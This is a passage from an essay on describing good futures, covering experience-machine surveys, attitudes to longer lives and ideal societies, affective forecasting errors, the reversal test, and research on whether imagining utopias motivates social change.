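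This appeal to the reader's own best moments avoids two of the faults Karnofsky finds in utopias. Those moments don't seem alien to her, and everyone remembers different ones, so nobody has to accept someone else's idea of happiness. It is also reasonable to think that experience could get better than anyone has known, since evolution didn't shape the human brain to produce the best possible experiences. But the letter gives the reader very little idea of how she would spend an ordinary Tuesday two hundred years after arriving, the kind of day Yudkowsky advises people to imagine. Karnofsky therefore counts the letter among the abstract utopias.

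Bostrom has elsewhere defended leaving out the details with a joke about apes. If the great apes had considered whether to evolve into humans, they might have listed unlimited bananas as an advantage. They would have been right, but they would have missed nearly everything else humans care about. A detailed utopia might likewise leave out the best things because its author can't yet imagine them.

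This is a good reason not to treat any description as complete, but it is less useful as advice to writers. If an author says only that the future will be wonderful beyond understanding, readers have no more to look forward to than the congregations whose preachers promised them "bliss". An incomplete description can still give readers some reason to be interested, as hearing about the bananas would have done for an ape.

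A writer can also describe improvements separately, without fitting them into one world. She might suggest friendships that last for centuries, a childhood with loving adults for everyone, and learning that feels like a game. Readers can like one suggestion and ignore another, so the list doesn't sound like orders. She can also leave some questions open, such as how much privacy people would want. But a list doesn't show whether its items are compatible. For example, living in a village where everyone knows everyone else helps people form close friendships but makes it harder to keep secrets.

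Dickens's method may be the most promising for fiction. He presents the Cratchits' dinner without claiming that it is perfect or that everyone should live as they do. A writer could present a good future in the same way, by following a few people through one day in which something they care about might go wrong. A boatbuilder with a leaking hull and an impatient cousin would be enough to start with. A reader who hates boats needn't feel threatened, because nothing in the story implies that she would have to build one. Showing that the boatbuilder still enjoys her life two centuries later would be much harder, since a story that included every day in between would be unreadable even if all the days were good.

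## What people say they would choose

A reader who dislikes a written utopia may dislike only the writing. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the options in a few sentences and asking people which they would choose. They have asked many times about choosing between pleasure and reality, less often about very long lives, and rarely about whole societies.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You might seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and while inside you would believe it was really happening. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people could have machines too, so nobody would need you to stay out and look after them.

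Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And they don't want to be shut inside a world that other people made. He then imagined two more machines to supply what was missing. A transformation machine would make people brave or witty, and a result machine would produce whatever effects they would have had on the world. He thought people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them. Bostrom's solved world comes close to offering all three machines, so whether people would refuse them matters to anyone trying to describe a good future.

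Most philosophers agree with Nozick. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered would not enter the machine and 13% would. Of the 967 who answered a question about well-being, which let them endorse more than one theory, 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism. Fun theory's rejection of hedonism is therefore the usual view among philosophers. But many of them learned about the machine from textbooks that present it as a refutation of hedonism, so their training may partly explain their agreement.

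### Asking people to unplug

People might refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by asking students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation. In the version quoted in McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), the people running the machine apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can return to real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

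According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the students who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them. The figure was 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's review of these tests, *The Experience Machine*, reports only the 13%, which makes the effect of reversing the choice look much bigger than it was.

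De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) describes some of the evidence that this bias is common. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. Because the items were assigned at random, about half should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did. In another, one group of electricity customers had more reliable service and another had lower prices. When asked to choose, around 60% preferred the combination of reliability and price they already had, and 6% preferred the other group's.

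The same bias probably affects answers about the machine, but it can't explain all of them. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports that 16% of 79 students said they would plug into Nozick's original machine. Suppose that everyone either always prefers reality, always prefers the machine, or stays wherever they start. The 16% who would leave reality must then prefer the machine, and the 54% who would leave De Brigard's machine must prefer reality. The remaining 30% would stay wherever they start.

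These figures are rough because the two groups of students answered different questions and De Brigard had only 24 students for each version. With samples that small, the true share behind his 54% could easily be between 35% and 72%. His students would also have been giving up their present lives, not a life of bliss. Still, the calculation suggests that a preference for reality explains more of the refusals than status quo bias does.

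Some refusals have other causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused in Weijers's study had rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 10% had imagined something frightening that wasn't in the scenario. Weijers included in that 10% people who complained that the machine was unnatural, though this is close to one of Nozick's own reasons. Among students in neither group, about three quarters refused.

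Weijers then tried to write a fairer scenario, which is quoted in full in Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). A stranger learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of 82 people thought the machine would be best for him.

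The rise from 16% to 55% may not be due to status quo bias alone, because Weijers made several changes to the scenario. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of conference slides, separates their effects. Removing distractions from the story added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change deals directly with the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, but people might just care more about a stranger's comfort than about whether his achievements are real.

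A preference for your own life isn't always irrational, either. Someone who leaves the machine for Monaco gives up everyone she has ever known, and she loves them even if they don't exist. It would be odd to compare her reluctance with a student's reluctance to swap a mug. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests risk aversion as another possible cause. This could also be reasonable, because she knows her present life and has only a stranger's word for the other one.

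### Real friends and real feelings

In 2018, Weijers tested the importance of relationships. He asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that they had already tried and found far more enjoyable than ordinary life. When he told them to ignore the effects on other people, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He asked another 101 people to imagine the same offer, but with all their family and friends already in machines of their own and permanently out of reach. In this case, 68% would accept.

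Weijers concludes that reality is much less attractive without the people in it. That seems right, but it doesn't help hedonists much. In both scenarios, the machine provided improved versions of your favourite people, so anyone who cared only about how being with them felt should have accepted the first offer. The 26-point difference suggests that many people wanted their actual friends rather than convincing copies.

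He also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. People who were flourishing were more likely to refuse. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, it makes sense, because unhappy people have less to lose by leaving.

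Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants would use a machine and 53% would take the pill. Part of the difference may be that pills are familiar. But the pill also leaves the world unchanged. A woman who takes it keeps her real husband and job, and only feels better about them than she otherwise would. The choice is between pleasure and feelings that fit the facts, so the result suggests that about half of people would accept a technology that improved only how life feels, but it doesn't show that they would give up reality.

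### What is left of Nozick's argument

The experiments count against the claim that nearly everybody would choose reality over any amount of pleasure. But Nozick's case against hedonism can succeed without that claim, as long as people think contact with reality adds something to a life beyond the pleasure it brings.

Rowland tested this by changing the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But Rowland had also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most described reality as mattering in itself.

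Weijers and Nicholls (2018) identify another difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts should still choose reality for Boris, because there is a 1% chance that reality is worth something and he gives up nothing to get it. Rowland's result therefore doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality. The other studies are more informative about that, because in most of them people had to give something up.

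| Real life on offer | Machine life on offer | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's, equally pleasant | Equally pleasant | 10% |
| Your present life | Any experiences you like | 16% |
| Your present life | Far more enjoyable, in a clearer scenario | 42% |
| Unknown | Your present life | 46% |
| A rich artist's life in Monaco | Your present life | 50% |
| A stranger's, less enjoyable | Far more enjoyable | 55% |
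| Your present life without family and friends | Far more enjoyable | 68% |
| A maximum-security prison | Your present life | 87% |

The studies differ too much in wording and participants for exact comparisons, but far more people chose the machine when real life was lonely or miserable. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people answering these questions work out what they would gain and lose rather than judge what is valuable in itself. Rowland similarly thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight, so they would accept a false life if the real one were much less pleasant.

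These results bear on Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. One of his examples was a mind whose discoveries and lovers are all unreal. If unreality alone made a life worthless, nobody should choose the experience machine over an ordinary life, but between 42% and 55% of people chose it in Weijers's later scenarios. For them, reality seems to be one good among several, and enough pleasure can make up for its loss. This fits the claim that value has many parts better than the claim that losing reality would ruin everything.

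### From choices to values

Even if everyone refused the experience machine, it wouldn't follow that refusing was good for them. Most people want to be rich, for example, but someone who doesn't care about money isn't necessarily making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. According to the argument, so many people care about reality for its own sake because reality is valuable in itself. Each bias that researchers find weakens this inference by offering another explanation for some of the refusals.

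In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick wrote that people want to be in touch with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if they didn't want it. A survey can't test that claim. A desire theorist can use the answers more simply, but she must draw different conclusions for different people. If 42% want the machine after careful thought, she should say that it would be good for them and bad for most of the others.

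There is only weak evidence that trained judgement is a better guide than a poll. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) compared philosophers with other people on several versions of the machine and found the philosophers only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had imagined the scenario wrongly in some way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the question was only about what would be good for the person choosing. The 77% of philosophers who refused the machine in the PhilPapers survey may therefore include many who were thinking about their duties.

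In a survey described in an abstract in Slashdot's *What Do People Want?*, 3,358 people made more than a million choices involving 126 aspects of well-being. Economists used these choices to estimate how much people value a one-point increase in each aspect, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimates can show whether people want many things or only pleasure, and how they weigh one against another. They are less useful for testing fragility, because the value people place on a small gain may not show how much a total loss would matter to them. Someone with plenty of friends might give up little for another one but would hate to have none.

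### A very long life

Philosophers are much more divided about immortality than about the machine. PhilPeople reports that, of the 1,113 who answered the PhilPapers question, 45% would choose immortality, 41% would not and 14% gave another answer. The gap between yes and no could be due to chance in who answered.

Respondents were asked only whether they would choose immortality, with no mention of whether they would stay healthy or could ever change their minds. Some may therefore have pictured a life that could never end, and others a life they could choose to end. We also can't assume that all of the 41% agreed with Williams about boredom. Some may have been worried about overcrowding, or about outliving everyone they loved.

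Whether people would choose immortality can also depend on how they would get it. When the same survey asked whether someone would survive if a digital copy replaced her brain, 27% said she would survive and 54% said she would die. A philosopher who wants to live for ever could still refuse if this were the only way.

In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatment and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought that most other people would. Perhaps some people wanted the extra years but felt it would be greedy to say so. Respondents also had to guess what the years after 90 would be like, because the survey offered slower ageing with no guarantee of good health.

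People's guesses about what a longer life would be like seem to affect whether they say they would choose one. A comment under *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, compares two studies that offered a treatment to halt ageing. More people said yes in the study that also guaranteed physical and mental health. The commenter suggests that the wording leads people to think either about the troubles of old age or about the benefits of lasting health. Their answers might differ less if they first had to write down what a longer life would involve.

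Wording probably does influence people in this way, but a guarantee of health also makes the offer better. A woman who watched her mother spend ten years in a nursing home could sensibly refuse thirty extra years of life without that guarantee and accept them with it. Her answers would be consistent, unlike the preferences of the students in the mug experiment, which depended on what they had been given at random.

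We can learn very little about boredom from a survey that leaves health open, because people who decline a longer life may be afraid of frailty instead. Elina Makropulos was bored even though she never grew old. A researcher could separate the two fears by offering everyone the same number of years and varying whether health is guaranteed and whether people may end their lives when they like. If frailty is the main worry, many more people should accept when health is guaranteed. If they are afraid of being trapped in a dull life, the option to stop should make a bigger difference. Even then, the answers would show only how people expect to feel after two hundred years, and those expectations could be wrong.

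### Ideal societies

A person can want something for herself without wanting a world where everyone has it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every being that can feel is connected to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no imaginary world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that people should want to achieve.

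That is far below the 42% who would enter a machine in Weijers's study, but in Inglis's scenario everyone is connected, the pleasure has no content, and the question is about a good future for all rather than what is best for one person. Any of these differences could have lowered the figure. The result fits Bostrom's view that pleasure needs some experience to go with it, and it is a reason for caution about filling the universe with bliss alone. It is weaker evidence about a future where people have pleasure along with friends, music and discoveries.

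Karnofsky's poll is more relevant to fun theory because respondents rated descriptions of whole societies. As he reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he took the most appealing descriptions he could find, added some of his own, and surveyed several hundred people online. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

The best-scoring one emphasised freedom. People could do anything that didn't interfere with someone else's life, and could choose their own work and their children's education. Everyone could afford whatever they wanted, felt happy and fulfilled, and had close friends. A version without the promise of happiness and wealth came third, so freedom seems to have been attractive in itself. But even that version said people could do whatever they wanted, which some readers may have taken to mean they could afford to.

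A description built around government did very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because most of the people he surveyed were on the political left. They may have disliked the amount of government, or they may have doubted that any government would deliver what the description promised. The second explanation would mean that people doubted the route to the society rather than disliked the society itself, much as someone might worry that Nozick's machine would break down. A follow-up question could separate the two explanations by asking how likely people thought the society was to work as described.

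An average score can also hide how much people like particular descriptions. Suppose each of ten descriptions gets a 5 from a different tenth of the people and a 3 from everyone else. Every description then averages 3.2, even though everyone gave one of them a 5. Karnofsky's result shows that no single description pleased nearly everyone, as his own point about homogeneity would predict, but it doesn't show that most people disliked all of them. For a future with many communities, it would be more useful to know how many people gave at least one description a 5.

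When psychologists asked people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States to describe their ideal society, most answers fell into a few types: a modern green society, a simple life close to nature, a high-technology future and a religious society. Each type had supporters in all four countries, though some were more common in one country than another.

The small number of types is encouraging, since a world of many communities might need only a handful of basic designs. But someone who longs for a simple life close to nature would probably hate the high-technology future, and the two societies might not be able to exist near each other. Supporters of a religious society might also value it only if their neighbours belonged to it too. It would therefore help to ask people whether they would live in each society and whether they would mind if others did. Their answers would show how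 many kinds of community people want and whether those communities could coexist.

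## Errors people make when they picture a future life

A woman who turns down two hundred years of healthy life is predicting how she would feel, and she may be wrong. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have found many errors in them. These errors could explain why good futures look unattractive only if they made those futures look worse than they would be, and some of the best-known errors often make them look better.

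### How long a feeling lasts

*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) reports that Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found that people greatly overestimate how long they will stay upset after a romance ends or a university denies them tenure. Psychologists call overestimating the strength or duration of a future feeling "impact bias". *Time heals all wounds?* describes similar errors about grades, pregnancy tests and diets, and suggests that people make them because they base their forecasts on extreme cases, which are the easiest to remember. Someone trying to imagine endless leisure may likewise judge it by the dullest Sunday of her childhood.

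Impact bias leads people to overestimate future pleasure as well as distress, so it should often make a good future look too attractive. Yudkowsky's peasant makes this mistake when he hears about the streets of gold. The bias makes a future look worse only if people are thinking about what they would lose. A woman offered an extra century of life may picture outliving her husband and overestimate how much of that century she would spend grieving.

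The evidence is mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that people in some studies underestimate their feelings or predict them accurately. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports an objection from Levine and colleagues, who attribute much of the apparent error to the questionnaires. Suppose a voter is asked how she will feel if her candidate loses, and she predicts her feelings about the defeat. Weeks after the loss, a researcher asks how she feels in general, when she is mostly thinking about other things. Her answer may differ from her forecast even if she correctly predicted how she would feel about the defeat.

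This is a good criticism of the experiments, but a weaker defence of forecasts about utopia. Someone deciding whether she would like to live somewhere needs to know how she would feel in general, and the voter shows how easy it is to answer a different question. *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that people facing choices such as which medical training programme to prefer predicted the strength of their feelings better than the frequency or duration, which matter most in a life of two centuries.

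### Students in California and the Midwest

Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in Southern California and two in the Midwest. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at another of the universities. Adjusted for demographic differences, the students' ratings of their own lives differed by only 0.01 points between the regions. But Midwesterners predicted that life would be 0.57 points better in California, and Californians predicted a difference of 0.64 points.

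The students were right that Californians enjoy their weather more. Satisfaction with winter was about four points higher there. But the students were wrong to think this would make much difference to how people rate their lives overall. They also rated climate as more important when thinking about someone in the other region. People give too much weight to whatever they are paying attention to, an error that Schkade and Kahneman call a focusing illusion and that is also commonly called focalism. In a separate survey of 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic thought that paraplegics were in bad moods more often than good ones, by 43% to 32%. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative thought the opposite, by 53% to 20%.

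The California study compares different people at one time, so it can't show what would happen to a student who moved. Perhaps those who hated snow had already gone to California. Loewenstein and Frederick found something similar in 1997 with a different design. They asked one group how various changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, and another group how matched changes had affected theirs over the last ten. The first group expected much larger effects than the second reported. This supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the California result.

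A description of a utopia consists mostly of differences from the present, so readers are likely to give those differences too much weight. This makes the place look too good or too bad, depending on the differences. Readers will overestimate how wonderful free afternoons would be and how oppressive a taboo on thanking people would be. Someone reading about *Walden Two* easily forgets that its members would spend much of the day on ordinary things like eating and gossiping.

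Another result from the same survey may better explain why utopias put people off. Students rated their own lives at 2.79 on average, but predicted only 1.99 for a similar student elsewhere. This gap is larger than the advantage they imagined for California. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people generally expect to do better than others like them. If readers picture a utopia as a place where other people live, they may underrate it for the same reason, though the students were not asked about utopias.

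### Getting used to a better life

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. In the most famous study, from 1978, Brickman and colleagues found that lottery winners and paraplegics each differed only slightly from other people in life satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman also cite a study in which people who had lost a loved one felt good as often as before within a year. They think people adapt partly because their attention moves away from the change. A lottery winner eventually spends most of the day thinking about other things.

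Panel studies, which follow the same people for years, are better evidence than comparisons between winners and everyone else. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, note that life satisfaction in such studies is generally stable, with no steady rise or fall. But individual ratings can change considerably even when the average doesn't. Among the 2,390 American adults they analysed, who rated their lives from 0 to 10 and did so again nine years later, the typical person's rating moved by about one point, up or down. Some of this is probably noise, since an equally happy person may answer 7 one day and 8 another. Still, these figures give no reason to think that everyone returns to a fixed level whatever happens.

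Adaptation also has exceptions. Schkade and Kahneman mention that some kinds of cosmetic surgery have lasting benefits, and the Midwestern students still disliked their winters. Whether the winters count as an exception depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist would count each unpleasant hour of cold against the Midwest, while someone who goes by overall life satisfaction would see no difference between the regions.

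People who forget about adaptation expect too much joy from pleasant changes and too much misery from strange ones. Franklin's horror at the twenty-first century might fade after a few years of living in it. People who know about adaptation can wrongly decide that no improvement is worth the trouble. A cure for a painful disease spares people the pain, even if they rate their lives no higher ten years later.

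### Tastes that change

People also judge the future by tastes they may not keep. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through a French television show's website. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' reports, so that both concerned the same decade of life. The younger people expected less change in their personality, values and preferences (such as their favourite food) than the older people reported.

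In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and their average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play in the coming week, and their average was $80. People seem willing to pay extra for a future that suits who they are now.

This error makes a future look worse if it suits tastes people haven't acquired yet, and better if it suits the ones they have. It is also relevant to Williams's argument about boredom. Someone who expects to keep her present interests for ever will naturally worry about exhausting them, but if she underestimates how readily she will acquire new ones, she has less to fear from boredom than she thinks. She may still ask, as Williams did, why she should care now about satisfying interests she doesn't have.

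Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, criticized these studies for relying on people's memories of their past selves. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check those memories against a panel of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, the panel scored 0.52, people describing their past selves scored 0.51, and people predicting their future selves scored 0.65. The memories therefore look accurate, while the predictions look like underestimates of change.

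But the comparison isn't quite fair, because people who take a test twice, years apart, will give somewhat different answers even if they haven't changed, whereas everyone in the French samples described both selves in one sitting. Real change in the panel was probably smaller than 0.52 suggests. If so, people exaggerated their past changes as well as underestimating future ones. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction, so their best guess for each trait is their present score. To deal with this, the researchers asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed or would change as a person, and found the same gap.

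Busseri and Harris tested forecasts better, by comparing people's predictions with what later happened to the same people. In their sample, 36% expected too little change in their life satisfaction, 26% expected too much and 38% were right to the nearest point. Ignoring direction, the average predicted change was 0.82 points and the average actual change was 0.97. Quoidbach and colleagues stress the difference between the averages, while Busseri and Harris stress that most people didn't underestimate change. Both descriptions are correct, but the direction of people's errors matters more for fun theory. People in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect too much improvement, and those over seventy tended to expect too much decline.

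The illusion may also apply mainly to personality. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* checks public beliefs about how people change against long-term data. People underestimated changes in personality in nearly every comparison, but did so for leisure and social life in fewer than four out of ten. They may expect their hobbies to change but still expect to remain the same sort of person.

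### Doing the same thing twice

The most direct evidence on boredom comes from *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019), which describes seven studies with 3,356 people. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others actually did it again. The first group expected less enjoyment than the second group had. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, O'Brien's explanation is that people imagining a repeat just replay the first experience in their minds, while people who watch a film again can notice things they missed.

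This error makes a long life look worse than it would be, and it supports Fischer's claim about repeatable pleasures. In *Bored?*, an article for ISSEP, a society of existential psychologists, O'Brien cites this paper and two later ones, from 2022 and 2023, as work from his own laboratory. Replications by other researchers would be more convincing.

His results are consistent with repetition reducing enjoyment. Hot Air's *People underestimate how fun it will be to do the same thing twice* (2019) explains that a second viewing within a day is probably less enjoyable than the first, though better than people expect. Suppose someone enjoys a film at 8 out of 10, predicts 5 for the second viewing and actually enjoys it at 7. If each further viewing is also seven-eighths as enjoyable as the one before, the tenth repeat will score only about 2. She would then have been too pessimistic about watching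 the film again tomorrow, but right to expect boredom by next month. Longer gaps between viewings might prevent this, but O'Brien's comparison of predicted and actual enjoyment doesn't tell us how long they would need to be.

### One's own future and the country's

A utopia is a future for a whole society, and people think about their society's future differently from their own. Shrikanth, Szpunar and colleagues (2018), in *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, measured how easily different kinds of future events came to mind for 691 people. Li and Szpunar (2021), in *Biases in Personal and Collective Future Thinking*, summarise the result as a positive bias for personal futures and a negative bias for collective ones. When people think about their country's future, they list more worries than things they are excited about.

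This finding has a better replication record than most of the others. In three experiments, Peña and Rajaram (2025, *Do emotional and social primers change the pessimism in collective future thinking?*) tried to change the negative bias by first showing people examples of good, bad or neutral national futures, but the bias stayed about the same. They describe it as widely replicated in the United States, and researchers have also observed it in other countries.

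The bias could make a good society harder to believe in, which may be one reason Karnofsky's description built around government did so badly. But worrying about your country isn't the same as disliking an ideal one, and many of the worries may be justified. A description might avoid the problem by starting with a smaller group. *Autobiographical Memory and Its Role in Collective Cognition* (Szpunar, 2026) reports four studies of neighbourhoods, workplaces and nations in which remembering tangible experiences with a group made people more positive about its future. A reader who remembers a good street party may find it easier to look forward to life in a settlement of sixty people than in a happy nation.

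In *Things could be better*, Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery (2022) seem to have found the opposite of this pessimism. They showed 243 people random items from a list of 52, such as phones, pets and the economy, and asked how each could be different. About 90% of them thought mostly of improvements. They suggested waterproof phones, YouTube without adverts and even immortal pets, although pets were already the highest-rated item.

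One objection is that people take "How could it be different?" as a request for improvements, and a slight majority of another group said they would read it that way. Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery therefore asked 158 people how things could be "better or worse", or "worse or better", and got nearly identical results. They repeated the finding with 95 Polish participants and with 307 people in China who answered in Mandarin. The finding wasn't due to improvements being easier to think of, since people offered a small bonus for listing more ideas came up with about five ways things could be better and 5.5 ways they could be worse. Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery published the work on a blog instead of in a journal, but put their data and materials online.

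The two lines of research are compatible because they address different questions. Shrikanth and colleagues studied the events that people look forward to or worry about, while Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery asked people what could be different. Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery also asked how likely each improvement was, and the most common answer was 0%. For example, someone can easily imagine a better economy and still expect a recession.

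The improvements were also separate and mostly small, so the studies don't show that people can combine them into a world they would want. If people automatically think of ways to improve whatever they are shown, they may also start finding fault with a perfect society as soon as they hear about it.

### From ten years to two hundred

None of these researchers studied a radically different future. The table shows the direction of each error and what people were asked to think about.

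| Tendency | Effect on how a good future looks | What people thought about |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating the impact of events | Better if they think of gains, worse if they think of losses | A break-up, a grade, a diet |
| Focusing on differences | Better or worse, depending on the difference | Another American university |
| Underestimating changes in themselves | Worse if the future suits tastes they don't have yet | The next ten years |
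| Expecting repetition to be dull | Worse | The same film, game or exhibit again |
| Worrying about the nation | Worse | Their own country |
| Thinking of improvements | Better, until they start improving the utopia | Phones, pets, the economy |

The focusing illusion probably applies to distant futures too, since any description of a life leaves most of it out. It may be larger there, because a student in Ohio has at least seen California in films and can fill in some of the ordinary details. O'Brien's result is harder to extend. If people enjoy a second viewing because they notice new things, the effect should weaken as they run out of things to notice.

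The sizes of these effects don't carry over to imagined futures. For example, we can't use a gap of 0.6 points between two American regions to estimate the gap between the present and a society without work. These errors are a reason for people to be less confident when they reject a strange future, but most of them can also make a bad future look good.

### Asking about a shorter life

Status quo bias, which De Brigard blamed for some refusals of the experience machine, makes nearly any change look worse. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect it without predicting anyone's feelings. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, we can ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she must think the present amount is better than any amount close to it. Few amounts can be better than all those close to them, so she needs to explain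 why we happen to have one that is.

Suppose healthy lives last eighty years, and someone thinks ninety would be too many and seventy too few. Why is eighty right? The President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking this in a report with a foreword by Kass. It worried that longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people should therefore give up some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It then said it wouldn't want shorter lives, but that the present average wasn't ideal either. Bostrom and Ord fairly complain that the council dropped the subject there.

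Someone can pass the test by giving a good reason to keep lifespans as they are. One reason might be that evolution has already found the best length. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make people's lives go well, and that conditions have changed since the Stone Age. A better reason is that changing lifespans would disrupt pensions and careers. They accept that this kind of disruption can be decisive. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles.

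They add a second test to deal with such costs. In it, pollution is about to shorten healthy lives from eighty years to seventy, and a drug that slows ageing would exactly cancel the loss. Most people would want everyone to take the drug. Years later the pollution clears, and because the drug's effect is permanent, people will live to ninety. Should they take up heavy smoking to get back to eighty? If not, ninety seems better than eighty, even with the costs of adjusting to it.

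The example is persuasive, but Kass could say that he refuses to smoke because damaging your own health is wrong, not because ninety years would be better. Bostrom and Ord set aside moral rules of this kind and consider only consequences. Neither test does much to counter Williams, who objected to an endless life but never claimed that the present lifespan was the right one.

Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes. It would be a coincidence if the best length of life fell between seventy and ninety years, but much less of one if it fell between eighty and eight thousand. Applying the test ten years at a time doesn't remove this limit. A woman who thinks three hundred years is ideal would accept 22 extensions of ten years, starting from eighty, then refuse both another extension and a return to 290. She would then have to explain why three hundred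 was right, and she could do so if people of that age had begun to lose interest in everything, as Elina did.

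## Does imagining a good future make people work for it?

People can misjudge a distant future without doing anything differently today. Yudkowsky thinks the misjudgement matters because people who can't imagine a future worth living in may lose the will to work towards one. Karnofsky makes the milder claim that people may not feel how much is at stake without an attractive picture of the long run. But feeling the stakes and working for a good future don't always go together. One woman might be deeply moved by a description of life in a thousand years and then go back to her usual work. Another might spend thirty years trying to prevent pandemics because they frighten her, and never picture what comes afterwards.

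Psychologists have tested a related claim, that imagining an ideal society makes people want to change their own. Much of this research comes from Julian Fernando, Yoshihisa Kashima and their colleagues in Australia, who built on the sociologist Ruth Levitas's view that a utopia can lead people to criticise their society, give them a goal to work towards, or compensate them for their society's troubles by offering an escape. If utopias mostly compensate people, a more attractive one might make them work less to change their society.

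### Writing about an ideal society

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in the first of three studies in *Functions of Utopia*, measured how often people imagine an ideal society and whether they think it worth doing. Kashima and Fernando, summarising the results in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, report that in one British and two American samples, people who scored higher were less satisfied with society and more willing to act to change it, but also more inclined to escapism.

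These correlations don't show that imagining a utopia causes any of this, so in the second study the researchers asked some American online workers to write about their "ideal or best possible society". Afterwards, they were less satisfied with society, less inclined to defend the existing system, and more willing to act to change it than a control group. The exercise had no effect on escapism.

The first two studies seem to disagree about escapism, but a single writing task may be too short to produce it, and is quite different from retreating into an imaginary world every evening for years. It is also possible that unhappy people both daydream more and think more about better societies, without either habit causing the other.

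The third study tested mental contrasting, an idea from the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen in which a person first imagines a goal and then the present obstacles to it. A student might picture herself speaking fluent Italian, then remember that she spends every evening watching television. Thinking about the obstacle is supposed to help her turn the wish into a plan. If so, people who imagined a utopia and then thought about their own society should have been more motivated than people who only imagined the utopia.

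The two groups were about equally motivated, and both were more motivated than a group that thought about the present first and the utopia second. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence for mental contrasting, but *More Than Idyll Speculation*, a later review by some of the same researchers (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), says they did not find complete support for it. People who only imagined a utopia may have compared it with the present without being asked, since anyone who writes that nobody sleeps on the street has probably thought about people who do.

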